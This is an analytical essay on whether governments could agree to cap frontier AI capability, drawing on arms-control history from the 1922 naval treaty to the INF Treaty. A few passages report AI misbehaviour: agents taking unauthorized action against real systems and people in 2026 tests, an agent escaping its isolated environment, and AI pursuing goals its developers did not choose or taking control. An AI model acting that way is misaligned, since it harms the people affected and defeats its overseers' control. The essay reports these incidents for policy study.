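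In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token in a text. To measure its progress, researchers give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A perfect predictor would score zero, so lower scores are better. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI uses its internal source code as the test text.

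overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the scores. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, or at roughly 50 per cent.

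Under his proposal, developers would agree on a score that none of them would pass until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. The measure has a clear advantage over compute because it also reflects improvements in software. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers it a much better guide than compute alone for that reason. It also quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If he is right, negotiators choosing between 0.70 and 0.65 would not know which abilities they were forbidding.

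Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own scores, but he saw three drawbacks in using the measure as a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and receive rewards for success. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall scale of ability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

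Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could, with almost no effort, make its score look worse without weakening the model. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

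OpenAI's results support the first objection. Its perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of ability began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because each divides text into tokens differently. An outside inspector who tested models on OpenAI's private code would have to trust OpenAI, and a developer could train its model on any test text that became public.

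Kaplan would track perplexity alongside how capable a model is once its training is complete, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes related measures, including the share of AI research that AI itself performs and how well people oversee AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). These are closer to what people fear, but measuring them requires access to a company's internal records.

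OpenAI's leaders took up Pachocki's idea on 30 November. They wrote that developers should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that the leaders did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

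### International talks since 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement agreeing to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks. Sixteen developers separately made voluntary commitments. Each promised to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

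The companies' promise is the closest thing to a capability limit in any of these talks. But each company sets its own threshold, decides whether its models have reached it, and can change the threshold later. China did not sign the ministerial statement, although a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined the commitments.

In September 2025 the Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. It wanted a political agreement on prohibitions that outsiders could verify, with independent tests before a model's release and an international body able to audit developers. Its organizers found that participants in their workshops agreed on six subjects:

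- mass manipulation
- children's safety
- loss of control over AI
- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons

The list mixes uses with capabilities. Mass manipulation is a use of AI, while help with making weapons is usually a matter of what a model can do. By early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had not concluded such an agreement.

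The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and the co-chairs wrote a summary. The summary is their own account, and governments do not have to agree to its wording. A single government therefore cannot block it, as it could under a consensus rule, but the summary also does not commit anyone to a limit. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the Security Council to back shared standards for frontier AI.

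The United States and China have taken a different approach, agreeing in September 2026 to a dialogue about AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. They followed this up in November, the month of the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions. An incident channel can help one government learn quickly whether a failure in the other country was an accident or an attack, but it does not limit the capability of the models either country can build.

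### What twenty jurisdictions forbid

Domestic rules are better evidence of what governments are willing to prohibit. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and the EU, and found 127 prohibitions in force, in official guidance or in draft bills. Of these, 90 forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability, and 13 forbid an outcome, meaning a specified harm regardless of the system's design or anyone's intention.

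About half of the use bans (roughly 45) are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans (roughly five). Nineteen of the 24 capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India, where most such rules are guidance. None of the 127 prohibitions defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

The most dangerous abilities have the fewest rules. The study found one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities. More rules deal with loss of control, but they differ so much that negotiators could not simply copy a common rule into a treaty. Ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates says that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and a way to switch systems off immediately. India's guidelines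 require a person to approve critical actions, and the EU's code of practice directs developers not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

Schwab and colleagues suggest that use bans are more common than capability bans because they often extend existing law. A country that already outlaws sexual images of children can extend that statute to images made by AI, and the same police and courts can enforce it. A ban on a model's capability usually has no such law to build on.

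Even so, many of the prohibitions would be hard to enforce. Fifty-six per cent of the 127 do not specify who would detect a breach. The strictest are often the hardest to enforce, since 27 of the 39 absolute bans specify no means of detection.

These figures fit the hypothesis, but the study has limitations. It is a working paper, and it leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. It also excludes military and national security rules, where a government might have secret limits or none. The researchers chose the jurisdictions rather than sampling them at random. They counted sections of legal texts, so a government that spreads one rule over several sections appears to have more rules. They did not examine whether anyone obeys the rules.

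None of the twenty jurisdictions is home to a frontier developer as the study defines it, so their governments cannot easily stop a company from training a model, but they can punish people who misuse one within their borders. Their preference for use bans may therefore reflect what they can enforce rather than what they would accept in a treaty.

### How a cap on training might work

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty to show that a capability limit could be verified. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and few companies can make them. The United States and China would lead a coalition that located existing chips, tracked new ones and inspected the data centres holding them. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first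 need continuous physical access to the chips.

Counting chips would not be enough, because better software would keep making models more capable below the cap. The treaty would therefore also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify. This ban is the treaty's weakest part, because a researcher can secretly test an idea on a few chips, while a data centre needs a large building and a great deal of electricity. The proposed remedies include interviews and whistleblower protection, which might work in some countries but would be much less reliable in one that imprisons people for revealing state secrets.

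Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would lose some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative could be human extinction. They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. Readers who think the danger is remote will find the sacrifices absurd, and the treaty's design cannot settle that disagreement.

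A cap also needs a way to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined comparable agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris climate agreement, and found none that specified when its purpose would be complete. Their exit terms mainly cover states that want to leave early. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the time before it preparing to race as soon as it arrived. A condition such as "when experts consider AI safe" is closer to what people care about, but states could argue indefinitely over whether AI had met it.

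Finke recommends keeping the cap in place for a fixed period. After that, an organization founded at the start of the period would set the conditions for relaxing the cap. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so the remaining members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

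Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a less drastic plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. He opposes a general pause. Developers would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies, and the government could block a risky training run. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. One advantage is that governments would not have to agree on the most capable model they could ever tolerate. They would still need a way to measure when one model is "much stronger" than another, and Kaplan suggests using his proposed measures for this.

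### Regulating uses or regulating developers

Schwab and colleagues summarize an argument by the policy analyst Anton Leicht that most countries should concentrate on how people deploy AI. Countries without a frontier developer have power over their own hospitals, banks and police, but little over how Americans train models. The EU has tried to regulate developers, and it has repeatedly delayed parts of its law.

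Another, more general argument for regulating only uses is that most dangerous abilities also have good applications. A model that can find flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. A ban on the ability would take it from both groups, whereas a ban on hacking punishes only the criminals. Use bans also do not become obsolete when software improves, because a ban on fraud applies however little compute the fraud takes.

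Supporters of regulating developers reply that the important decisions are made before anyone uses the model. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children, for example, depends on its training data and safety training. One developer can remove that ability from a model before millions of people get access to it, while the police would have to find each person who misused it. Removing an ability works less well when a model's parameters are public, since users can retrain it, but for such models acting after release may be too late.

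Rules on deployment may also miss the most capable systems. Anthropic's December 2026 figures included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November model was considerably more capable than the company's best public model. A law that applied only when customers started using a model would not cover these systems, even if they were already being used to help build their successors.

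The most basic objection to relying on use bans is that AI may cause harm without anyone misusing it. Scher and colleagues distinguish AI that is dangerous as a tool from AI that pursues goals its developers did not choose. A law against biological attacks can deter a terrorist through the threat of prison, but that threat would have no effect on the second kind of AI. If such a system became able to take control from people, punishment afterwards would be useless too.

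AI agents have already caused some small unintended harms. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of agents that took unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its isolated environment. The testers had not asked the agents to do any of this, so a ban on malicious use would not have prevented it.

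These incidents do not prove that AI could overpower humanity, and a rule on conduct could cover some of them. A government could forbid companies to run agents they cannot reliably stop, or make companies liable for whatever their agents do. But these rules would in effect regulate developers, since the company running the test is usually the one that built the model. To show that its controls were reliable, the company would also have to find out what the model could do.

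### Distrust of Chinese compliance

Many Americans who accept that AI is dangerous still oppose a treaty because they expect China to cheat. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and Scher and colleagues think an American pause would let the nearest Chinese company catch up in about six months. With a gap this small, a government could gain the lead by secretly breaking a cap for less than a year, and the Soviet Union hid its violation of the Biological Weapons Convention for far longer than that.

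This argument is strong against a promise without inspections but weaker against a treaty that allows them. Scher and colleagues assume that the two governments distrust each other, so their draft lets each use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other. China would also have reasons to doubt American promises. Leicht argues that international agreements cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. A freeze will also be easier to accept for the country that is ahead than for the one that is behind.

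A secret use of AI would usually be harder to detect than a data centre full of chips, so distrust is not a reason to prefer use bans. But the advantage of counting chips may not last. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring will get harder as more countries obtain AI chips and supply chains become less concentrated. As software improves, a government that wanted to cheat would also need to hide fewer chips each year.

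## Which explanations fit the cases

In 1987 two governments banned a class of missiles defined by range, while in 2026 the members of the CCW could not even agree to negotiate rules on how armies use autonomous weapons. The difference between limiting use and limiting capability therefore cannot fully explain which rules governments accept. Researchers have offered at least six other explanations: how hard the rule is to check, how closely the weapon resembles civilian technology, how simple the rule is, who would lose most from it, how much armies value the weapon, and how little the rule would change.

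### Inspections that reveal too much

Rivals seldom agree to stop arms races, even though the races cost both sides a great deal. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this is because inspections thorough enough to prove that a government isn't cheating would also show its rival how to attack the country. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but a government can always dispel that fear by letting its rival look everywhere.

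Coe and Vaynman model two countries, one that might secretly build a weapon and one that watches for it. Let τ be the chance that the watching country detects cheating in a given period. A lasting deal requires:

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

If transparency is below τ_min, cheating is worth the risk. If it is above τ_max, the watching country learns so much about its rival's weaknesses that it does better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. The minimum is higher for weapons that a country can build quickly and that would shift the balance of power. The maximum is lower when the weapon is kept near other secrets, as it would be on a military base. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no inspections can work. If spies and satellites alone provide the minimum transparency, the two countries need no inspectors.

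Iraq in the 1990s shows how a deal can fail. American officials wanted inspectors to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam's life, and the CIA, which was trying to have him overthrown, had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites like these. The United States concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

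The INF talks show how a deal can succeed. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided that their own country could not accept them. In the second round, they proposed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

This theory works less well for the ban on blinding lasers and the 1996 rules on mines, which states adopted without inspections. Coe and Vaynman could reply that such rules need hardly any checking because a country gains so little by cheating. That is reasonable, but it means that the low value of the weapons explains the agreements better than the ease of inspecting them.

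### Weapons that look like civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that people often use "dual use" for two separate problems. Outsiders may be unable to tell military use from civilian use, and so need closer inspections. The technology may also be so widespread that anyone who inspects it learns about much else. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, counting some more than once because they changed over time, and then looked at which agreements states had reached on each.

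| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognize | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships, aircraft, cruise missiles: agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognize | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

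A technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ballistic missile freeze, largely because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads. The two governments then agreed to limit the missiles without inspectors.

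The purpose of a satellite, by contrast, became harder to identify. In the 1960s American analysts could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for, but later spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Coe and Vaynman instead attribute the missile agreement to better spy satellites. The two accounts are compatible, since clearer photographs help only if the two kinds of rocket look different. But a 1971 American intelligence estimate is good evidence for Vaynman and Volpe's emphasis, because it focused on the differences between the rockets rather than on better cameras.

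### Why "none" may be easier than a number

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that enemies who cannot bargain openly tend to settle on limits that stand out from the alternatives. "No gas" is such a limit. If an army uses a little gas, its enemy cannot tell how much more will follow or where the new limit lies. CNAS makes the same argument about treaties and finds that complete bans on a weapon have usually lasted better in war than rules that allow it in some circumstances.

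Schelling's argument fits the INF Treaty and the Ottawa Convention, but not uranium enrichment. Iran refused to stop enriching but accepted numerical limits in 2015. A government that regards an activity as its right may find a numerical limit much easier to accept than a ban, because the other side concedes the right by agreeing to a limit.

A complete ban is not always easier to check than a limit above zero. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons would need less monitoring than a limit of zero. One hidden bomb would matter a great deal if no other country had any, but little if each had 100. Landmines and medium-range missiles are safer to ban completely than nuclear weapons because a few hidden ones would not decide a war.

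### Unequal sacrifices

A limit can preserve one country's lead or take it away. Pakistan has blocked talks on nuclear material because a limit would preserve another country's lead, and other countries resent the export rules on missiles for the same reason. Governments also propose limits that suit them. During the Cold War, the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapon in which the Soviet Union was ahead.

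An analysis in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine on security, finds that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. It also questions assumptions such as the conclusion of many analysts that arms control needs rivals of roughly equal strength. Nor do states need to want the same thing from an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several aims at once. For example, supporters of the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles could see it as a step towards disarmament, a way to make war less likely or an advantage for their own side.

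### Useful weapons and shallow promises

CNAS argues that the desire to ban a weapon depends on its military value weighed against its perceived horror. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but states have given up only chemical weapons because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective. Gas has some military value, since even the threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks that restrict their breathing and spoil their aim. But for most governments, that advantage has been too small to outweigh the suffering and the risk of retaliation.

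A weapon's value is easier to judge than its horror. As CNAS admits, it is unclear why being blinded by a laser should be worse than being killed. Some taboos seem to survive mainly because they are old. People may then reason in a circle, calling a weapon horrible because states have banned it.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, are more sceptical. Other scholars had found that states usually keep their treaties, with little need for punishment, but Downs and his colleagues argue that this may be because states choose treaties that require little. They compare judging treaties by compliance with judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has stopped rehearsing may make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. The three call a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from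 how they would have acted without it, and "shallow" if it does not.

Deeper treaties also need stronger punishments. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Each gains if both cut them, but gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the deal. A 5 per cent cut holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

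Cold War treaties give some support to the argument. SALT II, signed in 1979, reduced the number of launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Raustiala (2010) argues in *Information and International Agreements* that states write cautious treaties because they are often unsure how burdensome a commitment will be. These treaties mostly preserve the status quo, so violations are rare.

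The INF Treaty is harder to explain this way, and Downs and colleagues accept that it was deeper. They doubt that it was as deep as it looks, because Soviet politics was changing so much that the government might have cut its forces anyway. This may be partly true, but it weakens their theory, because if any large concession can be treated as something a government had already decided to make, no treaty could count as evidence against it.

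### The six explanations and the nine cases

In the table below, "yes" means the outcome is what the explanation predicts, "no" means it is roughly the opposite, and a dash means the explanation has little bearing on the case.

| Case | Hard to check | Dual use | "None" is simpler | Unequal cost | Value against horror | Shallowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Partly | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
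| Landmines | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Heritable genome editing | – | Yes | Partly | – | Partly | Partly |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Uranium enrichment | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Missile range | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| AI surveillance | No | Partly | No | – | Yes | Yes |
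| Frontier AI capability | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cases that an explanation does not fit are more informative than the ones it fits. Low military value cannot explain why two governments destroyed missiles that both considered vital. The simplicity of a complete ban cannot explain the EU's law on live facial recognition, in which negotiators chose a list of exceptions instead. If states accept agreements that require little of them, Russia should have accepted the last text on autonomous weapons that it rejected, unless it was judging the sacrifice by what the talks might eventually require.

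Genome editing fits several of the explanations poorly. A treaty against edited babies would be shallow and simple, so it should have been easy to agree on, yet nobody has tried to negotiate one. Shallow treaties may be easy to conclude, but they give governments little reason to start negotiating.

The many "yes" answers for frontier AI are weak evidence for these explanations, because governments have not yet negotiated a capability limit and all of the explanations can account for the absence of a treaty. Cases in which states did agree, or agreed to one rule and refused another, are much better tests.

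### Limits on warships and nuclear tests

Two older agreements show that states could accept numerical limits on weapons they valued. In February 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a naval treaty in Washington. It limited new battleships to a displacement of 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers.

| Country | Total tonnage allowed |
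|---|---|
| Britain | 525,000 |
| United States | 525,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 |
| France | 175,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 |

These limits were unequal, but Japan accepted them partly because Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. So the weaker side may accept an unequal limit if it gets something in return.

The five powers did not provide for inspections, and Coe and Vaynman think they did not need them. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. Governments also discussed limits on armies and aircraft between the wars, but those would have required inspectors, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain refused to accept them because its ministers feared that inspectors would discover what the First Lord of the Admiralty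 called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then stop believing in British protection.

The naval limits held back spending on large warships until the mid-1930s, but compliance was patchy, and spies could count ships much more easily than they could judge their weight. Downs and colleagues report that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by about 20 per cent. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, though the US Navy relied on a clause allowing extra weight for protection against air and submarine attack. Downs and colleagues also cite the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 per cent heavier than announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty.

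The limits also shifted naval competition to cruisers. The Washington treaty had restricted their size but not their number, which a further treaty limited in 1930.

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbade underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They observed the limit from 1976, but the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, mainly because yields were hard to measure. Each country estimated the other's yields from seismic waves, which traveled better through the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than through the rock in Nevada. American formulas based on Nevada therefore made Soviet tests look larger than they were. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of probable violations, but many seismologists disagreed.

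In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and a new protocol later allowed such measurements routinely. By the time the treaty entered into force, the Soviet Union had already held its last test. The limit also constrained both countries fairly little, since they kept warheads much larger than 150 kilotons and could test new designs at reduced power. Still, two hostile governments largely kept to a numerical cap, measured by a disputed proxy, for fourteen years before they agreed on how to check it.

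### Bombing cities and sinking merchant ships

States also agreed on rules about the use of bombers and submarines, and broke them in war. A 1907 Hague convention forbade attacks on "undefended" towns. Its negotiators did not foresee how poorly a city could protect itself against aircraft, or that almost any city with a few anti-aircraft guns might count as defended.

Britain and Germany nevertheless began the Second World War by avoiding each other's cities. Lamberth and Scharre recount that in August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain then bombed Berlin, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. The Blitz killed more than 40,000 British civilians. Allied raids later killed several hundred thousand Germans, and a single American raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people.

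The accident over London only partly explains the bombing of cities, because German aircraft had already bombed Warsaw in 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940. Unlike Poland and the Netherlands, Britain could retaliate against German cities. Fear of retaliation seems to have protected London better than the Hague convention did, just as it had helped to restrain the use of gas.

The rules on submarines put an even greater burden on the people who had to follow them. Before sinking a merchant ship, a submarine had to surface, give a warning and make sure the ship's crew was safe. Germany at first tried to comply in the First World War, but a submarine on the surface was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. In February 1917 Germany dropped the restrictions, and in April alone its submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping. Governments restated the rules in 1930 and 1936, and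 Germany accepted them. In the Second World War German submarines again sank ships without warning, and the US Navy ordered its submarines to do the same to Japanese ships within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

States agreed to both rules and later broke them, so these failures are consistent with the idea that states agree on uses more readily than on capabilities. When Britain proposed in Washington to abolish submarines, France and others refused. In a study of 48 wars cited by Lamberth and Scharre, the political scientist James Morrow found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. A rule that soldiers can break by accident, or can obey only by risking their lives, is therefore unlikely to last long.

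CNAS suggests that complete bans on military aircraft and submarines might have fared better than rules on their use. Bans would certainly have been clearer. But governments had already refused to ban submarines because they were useful, and navies later broke the rules on submarines for the same reason.

### Oil tankers and the easier rule to enforce

Oil pollution allows an unusually clean comparison between rules on conduct and rules on equipment, because both applied to the same countries and industry over the same years. Ronald Mitchell compared them in *Regime design matters* (1994). One set of rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and the other required tankers to carry equipment that reduced the need to discharge any.

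After a delivery, about 0.4 per cent of a tanker's cargo clings to its tanks. For an average ship this is 400 tons of oil, according to *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995). Captains used to wash this oil out with sea water and pump the mixture overboard. The strictest discharge rule limited a tanker to releasing 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity per voyage, or less than seven tons for the same ship. The equipment rules required newer large tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that the water never touched the oil, and to clean their cargo tanks with crude oil instead of sea water.

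Oil companies supported the discharge limits because they were cheaper. Most shipping states opposed the rule on separate tanks, which added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. They accepted it largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost more. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell, 1993) attributes the stronger rules to American pressure after more than fifteen years of failed policy.

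Tanker owners then obeyed the rule their governments had resisted. From 1954 to 1978, when the rules covered only discharges, tankers released between three and thirty times the legal limit. Almost all tankers complied with the later equipment rules. To catch an illegal discharge, authorities usually had to find a ship in the act on the open sea, whereas an inspector in any port could see whether a ship had separate tanks. Port authorities could also detain a ship without them, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Once a shipyard had installed the tanks, the captain also had little oily water to discharge.

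The rule that is harder to agree on may therefore be easier to enforce. This is a problem for anyone who recommends use bans only because states accept them readily. It also complicates the argument about shallowness, because owners complied better with the more expensive rule. Downs and colleagues reply that they would expect this, because the equipment rules carried much stronger penalties. Mitchell agrees that the penalties mattered, but gives equal weight to making violations visible and to preventing them.

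The comparison with weapons has limits. Tankers must visit ports, and no country saw a rival's dirtier fleet as a military threat. The equipment rules also required owners to add equipment but did not stop them from building larger or faster ships, so they resemble a requirement to install safeguards more than a cap on capability.

### How much nine cases can prove

Nine cases are too few to distinguish between six explanations. If each explanation predicted agreement or failure by coin toss, any given one would have about a 2 per cent chance of being right in at least eight of the nine cases, and the chance that at least one of the six did that well would be roughly 11 per cent. Hindsight also makes a good fit easier to find, because anyone who knows that a treaty succeeded is tempted to decide that the weapon was never very useful.

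The cases are not independent either. Many of the same diplomats negotiated on both lasers and landmines at one conference, and the end of the Cold War helped both the missile and the chemical agreements. The explanations also overlap. A weapon of little military value is easy to give up, so we cannot tell from the laser protocol whether the weapon's low value or the agreement's shallowness mattered more.

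Selection bias is a further problem, because states rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. The treaties that exist are therefore a biased sample of possible treaties. Vaynman and Volpe reduce this bias by including technologies on which talks failed and by examining every type of weapon that met their criteria. But they leave out technologies that serve only as components of weapons or improve other weapons. They explain that states gain little from restricting these technologies and that including them would have made their theory look stronger than it is. AI is mostly a technology of this kind, so their prediction that controls on military AI will fail goes beyond the cases that support their theory.

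### What survives, and where AI is different

The size of the sacrifice seems to best explain whether states agree. It fits the laser protocol, the 1996 mine rules and the exceptions in Europe's surveillance law, and it explains why Iran wanted so much in return for accepting limits. Unequal sacrifice is part of the same explanation, since governments compare what they give up with what their rivals give up. Whether states can recognize a breach without exposing other secrets explains more about the form of an agreement, such as whether it includes inspectors. A rule's simplicity matters most once it is in force, when soldiers and governments have to judge whether the other side has broken it.

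Whether a measure bans a use or limits a capability is still a rough guide to how much governments must give up. A use ban usually lets a government keep the technology for everything else, while a capability limit takes away the welcome uses along with the feared ones. The hypothesis fails in cases that don't fit this pattern, such as the technical limits on mines, which required governments to give up little, and the proposed ban on autonomous attacks on people, which would require them to give up a lot.

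AI could be easier to inspect than the battleships of 1922, because private companies develop most of it, whereas navies ordered those ships. Coe and Vaynman expect a country to risk less by opening civilian sites with no role in its defence, especially if a free press already reports much of what inspectors would learn. That would apply more to the United States than to China, and less to both as their armed forces come to depend on commercial models. Vaynman and Volpe, however, expect governments to refuse inspections because inspectors would need to see the inner workings of AI systems. Inspectors could count chips without seeing as much, but they would then learn less about what the systems are for.

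Software is also easy to copy. The Soviet Union could not recover an SS-20 after destroying it, but a developer that deletes an AI model may have a copy elsewhere. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a capability that a country can regain in hours needs closer monitoring than one that takes years to rebuild. If a single hidden model could give its owner a decisive advantage, a ban on such models would be as hard to verify as a ban on all nuclear weapons.

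Finally, AI changes much faster than battleships did, and negotiators have failed to keep up even with slower changes. In 1899 states banned the use of gas in projectiles, so at Ypres in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters. CNAS concludes that early rules on a new technology work better when they describe a weapon's purpose instead of its technical details, as the laser protocol does. That advice helps little when an AI model does harm that nobody intended.
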